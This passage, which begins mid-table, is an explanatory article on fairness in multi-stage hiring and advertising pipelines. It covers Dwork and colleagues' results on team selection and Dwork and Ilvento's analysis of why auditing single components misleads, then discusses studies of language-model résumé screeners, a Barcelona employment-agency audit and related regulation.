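|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.8 | 35 | 60 | 0% |
| 1 | Eve | 0.8 | 35 | 60 | 0% |
| 1 | Bob | 0.7 | 25 | 60 | 10% |
| 1 | Charlie | 0.5 | 5 | 60 | 30% |
| 1 | Dan | 0.2 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| 2 | Frank | 0.8 | 57 | 40 | 0% |
| 2 | George | 0.6 | 36 | 40 | 0% |
| 2 | Julia | 0.3 | 7 | 40 | 24% |
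| 2 | Ivan | 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | Harriet | 0.1 | 0 | 40 | 43% |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank gets 57 from the fixed pool and Alice gets 35, because she shares the top bonus with Eve. George even gets more than Bob, who is better qualified. With equal team bonuses, Alice gets 60 and Frank gets 40, because her teammates are stronger. Dan and Ivan are equally qualified, but Dan is almost twice as likely to be put on a performance plan. A rule that always picked the weakest member would widen that gap, because it would always pick Dan and never Ivan.

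These differences can make a well-meant hiring policy harm the people it should help. Suppose a company has had trouble keeping minority employees, so it places talented minority hires together for mutual support. It spreads talented majority hires across the other teams so that each team has one strong member. Dwork and colleagues call this "packing". Even if minority and majority candidates have the same range of qualifications and the same chances of being hired, the talented minority employees are in Alice's position and the talented majority employees are in Frank's, so the minority employees get smaller bonuses from a fixed pool and fewer promotions.

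The company might instead make each talented minority hire the only highly qualified member of a team, so that they stand out. This policy, called "splitting", removes the disadvantage under fixed pools and promotions but creates one under equal team bonuses. The talented minority employees are then in Frank's position, earning 40 while their majority counterparts earn 60. Splitting can also happen without any policy. If talented majority candidates turn down a low-prestige project, such as maintaining old Fortran code, recruiters may try harder to attract minority candidates who are less confident about their other options.

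### Making selection fair before the pay rule is known

Testing one combination of hiring and pay rules reveals little about whether another combination is fair. Employers change pay when the market changes, and the manager who sets bonuses may know nothing about how résumés were screened. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for selection steps that are "robust", meaning that the whole pipeline stays fair under every later scoring rule that a stated policy allows.

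For a person u in one cohort and a person v in another, the policy sets the largest difference in score that any permitted rule may produce. The people in charge of pay don't have to list their possible rules, and they can safely overstate the differences, though this leaves less freedom in selection. But they must choose a rule without regard to who was hired. For example, they can't switch to equal bonuses because they dislike the person who would have received the largest one.

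For each pair of people u and v, the selection step then has to cluster the cohorts that either might join. Within a cluster, no permitted rule can give the two people scores further apart than D(u, v). The selection step must also give u and v nearly the same chance of being placed in each cluster. Any permitted rule will then give them similar scores overall, because they face similar situations about equally often. Packing fails this requirement because Alice always joins a team with another top performer and Frank never does.

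Dwork and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for robustness, up to a constant factor. They also prove that roughly the same condition is necessary for some families of rules whose scores can vary far more between clusters than within them. If the scoring rules ignore teammates, all the cohorts fit in one cluster, and any fair selection step is robust.

### Swapping one member for another

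Under one practical policy, if v replaces u on a team and everyone else stays, v's score must be within D(u, v) of the score u would have received. The policy doesn't limit score differences between teams that differ by more than one such replacement. The selection step must therefore choose a team containing u with about the same probability as the same team with v in u's place.

PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling both meet this requirement when the comparison covers everyone. Under either method, if u is more likely than v to be selected overall, u is also at least as likely to join any given set of teammates. All the differences favor u, so their total can't exceed the permitted gap in selection chances. If the company had used either method, Alice and Frank would have been equally likely to join any four other people, and packing could not have occurred.

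Comparing only the people selected is harder, because small differences between rare events can become large once selection is taken for granted. WeightedSampling can fail this test by an arbitrarily large factor. Dwork and colleagues designed the Conditioning Mechanism for this purpose. To choose k people, it works as follows:

1. Give each person a weight from 0 to 1, with similar people getting similar weights.
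2. Toss a biased coin for each person, which comes up heads with a chance equal to their weight.
3. If at least k people get heads, choose k of them at random. Otherwise, start again.

The guarantee requires the weights to add up to at least 1.5k, so a company hiring 20 people needs a total weight of at least 30. On average, at least 30 people then pass the coin toss, and the company turns away about a third or more of them at random, so even a candidate with a weight of 1 can't be sure of a place. For cohorts of at least 12, the weights of two people may differ by at most their distance divided by 1.6. For smaller cohorts, the divisor is 13, which leaves little room to favour strong candidates.

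The proven protection is also loose. Among the people selected, the mass-moving distance between two people's scores can be up to 24 times the distance between the people. That bound fully protects people at distance 0 but guarantees nothing for pairs more than about 0.04 apart, though the mechanism may do better in practice. The mechanism also chooses people almost independently of one another, so a company can't use it to ensure that a team has the right mix of engineers, designers and product managers.

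### Planning the mix of a team

A second policy allows more structure in hiring but restricts pay more. It divides the population into quality groups, with people in the same group closer to each other than to anyone in another group. The scoring rule may use only a person's quality group and the number of teammates from each group, so two people in the same group must get the same score on teams with the same mix.

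The company decides how many people to take from each group, then runs any fair selection method within each one. This can even preserve the good part of packing, since the company could keep talented minority hires together as long as it also placed talented majority hires with the same number of equally talented colleagues. Everyone in that quality group would then join a team with the same mix and get the same pay.

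However, the shares the company takes from two groups may differ only by an amount that depends on the distance between the groups. Suppose there are 10 senior and 40 junior candidates, everyone within a group is identical, and the groups are at distance 0.3. If the company takes five of the seniors, which is half, it must take between 20% and 80% of the juniors, or 8 to 32 people. For the guarantee to hold among the people selected, the company must generally commit to a single mix in advance. The exception is when the metric puts everyone in the same group at distance 0 and people in different groups at distance 1.

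### Limits of the pipeline results

For some families of scoring rules, no way of selecting people is robust. Dwork and colleagues give an example with three equally qualified people, a, b and c, from whom a company must choose two. Both people chosen score 0 if they are a and b, 1 if they are a and c, and 0.5 if they are b and c. Fair selection requires choosing each pair a third of the time. When selected, a then averages 0.5, b 0.25 and c 0.75, even though teammates always get the same score. Only a change to the scoring rule or to the permitted teams can remove the unfairness.

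The constructions also cover only two stages and use the same similarity metric for both. Hiring an engineer and promoting one to manager require different skills, so two people who are equally qualified at the first stage may not be at the second. Dwork and colleagues leave pipelines with different metrics as an open problem, along with pipelines that rank people instead of scoring them.

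## What an audit of single components can and cannot show

Auditors often test one procedure at a time, such as a screening tool or a scoring rule. Dwork and Ilvento argue that auditors cannot tell from such tests whether a whole system is fair or unfair. Fair components do not guarantee a fair system, since the colleges, advertisers and pay rules described earlier are fair in isolation but produce unfair results together.

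Even a default setting in office software can cause such a failure. In one of their examples, a bank uses a fair classifier to sort loan applicants into categories by their probability of repaying. Loan officers see only the category, so they can't favour anyone within it. But the software lists applications by surname by default, and the bank has a limited number of loans to give, which run out before officers reach Zhang and Zou. An auditor who tested only the classifier would find nothing wrong.

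### An orchestra that looks biased

A component can also look unfair when tested alone and still be the right one for a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento's example is a school where the soccer team and the orchestra practise at the same time. Soccer tryouts come first, and anyone who makes the team has to join it.

Take two equally able musicians, with invented numbers. One is also good at soccer and makes the team half the time, so she reaches the orchestra audition with a chance of 0.5. The other doesn't play soccer and always reaches it. If the orchestra accepted both with a chance of 0.8, their overall chances of joining would be 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose it instead accepts the soccer player with a chance of 0.8 and the other musician with a chance of 0.4:

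Soccer player: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Other musician: 1 × 0.4 = 0.4

An auditor who looked only at the auditions would see that two equally good musicians had very different chances and conclude that the orchestra was biased. If the school then made the orchestra treat the musicians alike, it would create the gap that the auditor wanted to remove.

The method works for any number of students. Let q_w be the chance that student w reaches the audition, q_min the smallest such chance in the school, and p_w the chance that a fair orchestra would accept w. The orchestra gives each student who arrives a normal audition with probability q_min/q_w and otherwise turns them away. The student's overall chance is then

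q_w × (q_min/q_w) × p_w = q_min × p_w.

The gap between any two students is q_min times the gap in a fair orchestra with no soccer team, so it stays within the limit.

With this correction, the orchestra in the example rejects, without an audition, half of the students who don't play soccer. If the soccer team were certain to take some student, q_min would be zero and the orchestra could accept nobody. The correction also works only while the soccer team keeps choosing students as it does now. If the school dropped soccer, the same audition rule would actually be unfair, because equally good musicians would have chances of 0.8 and 0.4.

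Dwork and Ilvento extend the point to classifiers that rely on traits seemingly inappropriate for the task, such as parental status or sexual orientation. A classifier may use such a trait to offset the effect of another classifier that legitimately uses it to target people. This possibility doesn't excuse every classifier that looks biased, but it means an auditor needs to know who reaches a classifier before judging it.

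Some unfairness also cannot be corrected by changing any single component. If one school district can pay for instruments and teachers and a neighbouring one cannot, no audition rule in the first district will help the musicians in the second.

### When group averages mislead

Many audits compare groups, because this requires no similarity metric. Conditional parity is a family of group fairness definitions that require every protected group to have the same chance of the outcome among people with the same qualification. For any two groups a and b and any level of qualification z,

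chance of a yes for members of a at level z = chance of a yes for members of b at level z.

A test for conditional parity often works. If household-goods advertisers outbid an employer for ad space shown to many women, equally qualified men and women will see the job ad at different rates, and the test will detect the difference. But Dwork and Ilvento show that when decisions combine, the test can raise false alarms and miss real exclusion.

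The false alarm arises when people apply twice. Suppose that, at one level of qualification, half of group A has a 0.5 chance of acceptance and the other half is certain to be accepted, while everyone in group B has a 0.75 chance.

| People at this level | At least one acceptance, one application | Same, two applications |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, weaker half | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Group A, stronger half | 1 | 1 |
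| Group A, average | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Group B, everyone | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

The two groups have equal acceptance rates after one application but not after two, even though every gap between individuals has narrowed. The largest gap, between the two halves of group A, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The classifier could restore parity by giving everyone at this level the same chance, but that would discard accurate information about group A. Dwork and Ilvento call this violation of parity a technicality. Someone who cares about the groups might disagree, since 12.5% of group A is accepted neither time, twice the share in group B.

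The missed exclusion is more serious. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified for a job, and that 40 of the women are new mothers (the example is Dwork and Ilvento's, with invented numbers). Household-goods advertisers outbid the employer for every new mother. If the job ad reaches 30% of everyone else, 30 men and 18 women see it. The employer notices the imbalance and bids more for women, until the ad reaches half of the women who aren't new mothers. Now 30 men and 30 women see it, so conditional parity holds, but still none of the new mothers do.

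An auditor could find the problem by treating mothers as a separate group. But employers rarely hold data on parental status, and the law may forbid them to collect it. The household-goods advertiser is free to target parents, so the trait that explains the exclusion may be visible only to a company the auditor isn't examining.

The exclusion can happen even if no one adjusts their bids. Suppose a hospital advertises cancer screening to people over 50, a grocery service advertises to women, and both check that they reach all races equally. If the grocery service wins whenever both want the same person, older women miss the screening ad, while every racial group still sees it equally often. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the check can never detect this kind of exclusion if the two tasks are statistically unrelated, ties go the same way for everyone, and each classifier treats equally qualified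 people alike.

A cruder test, statistical parity, ignores qualifications and requires only that each group get its expected share of places. An employer could pass it by reserving places for men and women and filling them in order of arrival. If the strongest men and the weakest women happened to arrive first, the employer would hire them and still pass. Someone could later cite the women's poor performance as a reason to hire fewer women.

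### Teams with the same average

Averages can mislead in cohort pipelines too. Packing, described earlier, puts talented minority employees on stronger teams than their majority counterparts, so an auditor might look for differences in average team quality. In an example Dwork and colleagues call "adversarial ranking," an employer equalizes the averages but still holds minority employees back by building teams in which almost every minority member has a slightly more talented majority colleague.

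The table shows an invented case in which each team promotes one person on average and favours the most qualified as far as fairness within the team allows.

| Team | Group | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | 0.9 | 55% |
| 1 | Minority | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 | Majority | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | Minority | 0.1 | 0% |
| 2 | Majority | 0.8 | 55% |
| 2 | Minority | 0.5 | 25% |
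| 2 | Majority | 0.4 | 15% |
| 2 | Minority | 0.3 | 5% |

Both teams have an average qualification of 0.5 and an average promotion chance of 25%, so they would pass a check of either average. But of the two people with a qualification of 0.8, the minority employee has the lower chance of promotion. If the company promoted the best person on each team, the minority employee's chance would be 0% and the other's would be 100%. Equal bonuses within each team would remove the disadvantage, but they would stop rewarding individual talent.

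Dwork and colleagues show that a malicious employer could feasibly build such a pipeline while keeping the hiring step individually fair. Intent would be hard to prove because the employer could defend packing or splitting as support for minority employees.

Testing the whole pipeline as one unit would expose the gap in promotion chances, but Dwork and colleagues point out that such a test doesn't show designers which stage to change.

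### Testing language models that screen résumés

Both papers prove that certain combinations of components can fail or succeed, but neither examines a deployed AI system, so they don't show how often today's hiring software fails in these ways. Research on that software mostly measures differences between demographic groups, often in a single component.

*PopResume* (2026) examines language models, including some that also process images, as résumé screeners. It observes that audits often compare only the selection rates of demographic groups. Its method separates differences that arise from job-relevant qualifications, which the law may permit, from differences that arise from stand-ins for a demographic trait. This tests the screener better, but a recruiter's later decisions could still widen or offset any differences the method finds.

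*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) covers two steps, following interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. First, one model picks out the résumés closest to a job posting, then another summarizes them for the recruiter. The researchers change a résumé's demographic details while leaving most of its content the same. They measure whether the change affects the résumé's ranking enough to exclude it in the first step, and they measure systematic differences in the summaries in the second.

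Measuring each component separately helps to locate a problem, but the results can't simply be added together. If the first model leaves out a résumé, the recruiter never reads a summary of it, so a summarizer that treats everyone alike doesn't help the people already excluded. To find a candidate's overall chance, an auditor would have to follow the same résumé through both steps and the recruiter's decision.

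### An audit of a whole hiring process

One recent audit, Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), followed candidates through a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. It used about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. When an employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms. A commercial platform, TalentClue, returns matching profiles, and the analyst draws up a shortlist from them for the employer.

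Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The differences were larger in the shortlists. The ratio in the table is the women's rate divided by the men's, and US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
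| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The vacancies matched to women's profiles also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and this salary gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

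Galdón-Clavell presents this as evidence of what an audit of the model alone would miss. But the reassuring figures compare the people who registered with the people hired, so they already describe the whole process. The audit shows most clearly that an overall average can hide differences between kinds of jobs, much as the average for women hides the treatment of mothers in the advertising example. It doesn't test Dwork and Ilvento's claim directly, because nobody established whether the platform, the analysts or the employers were fair in isolation.

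The data also can't show whether the shortlists were unfair. The agency's records don't include skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not check conditional parity, let alone individual fairness. Nearly a quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender. The hiring figures are uncertain too, because the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist.

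A single audit can quickly go out of date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to fix it. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would tend to shrink the gap. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous monitoring. Her firm, Eticas, carries out such audits and might benefit from that recommendation, but the figures do give it some support.

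### What the law asks auditors to test

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. According to Galdón-Clavell, the law doesn't require employers to assess the hiring process around the tool. She cites Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit report. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them, and even an accurate ratio for a tool doesn't measure what recruiters do with its output.

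The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor performance throughout a system's life. The EU has postponed these duties, which now begin on December 2, 2027 for hiring systems and on August 2, 2028 for some others. Monitoring a system in use could reveal problems that a test before release would miss, but the law places this duty on the provider. Galdón-Clavell points out that the organisation using the system holds much of the necessary data, such as who applied and whom the analysts shortlisted.

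### When no auditor sees every stage

Whole systems are hard to audit in practice because different organisations often own the parts. In Barcelona, neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The agency also kept no record of the analysts' search terms or the people each search left out. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not tell how much of the gap came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

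Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the orchestra's correction works only if the orchestra knows each student's chance of making the soccer team, and that rival companies have little reason to share such information. They suggest that designers describe the people they expect each classifier to receive, the order in which those people will arrive and how its results will later be used. An auditor could then test the classifier under those conditions. But the description could invade people's privacy. If an employer learned how likely each woman was to see its ad before a household-goods advertiser claimed her, it could guess which women had recently had children.

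It may be easier to correct the final outcome than to trace the cause. Dwork and Ilvento note that people can often repair unfairness after the fact, whereas a credit agency can't take back data it has leaked. A free school lunch, for example, makes up for unequal access to lunch money without anyone working out why some children had none. Correcting the final outcome still requires observing it, which the Barcelona agency often couldn't do.

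With robust selection, described earlier, the organisations need to share less, because the first stage needs only the policy on later scores. Dwork and colleagues prefer this to placing requirements on future designers, which they consider nearly unenforceable. But someone must still state the policy and make sure later stages follow it. Barcelona's analysts had no written criteria for their shortlists, so the agency could not have given TalentClue such a policy, even if the company had been willing to redesign its search around one.
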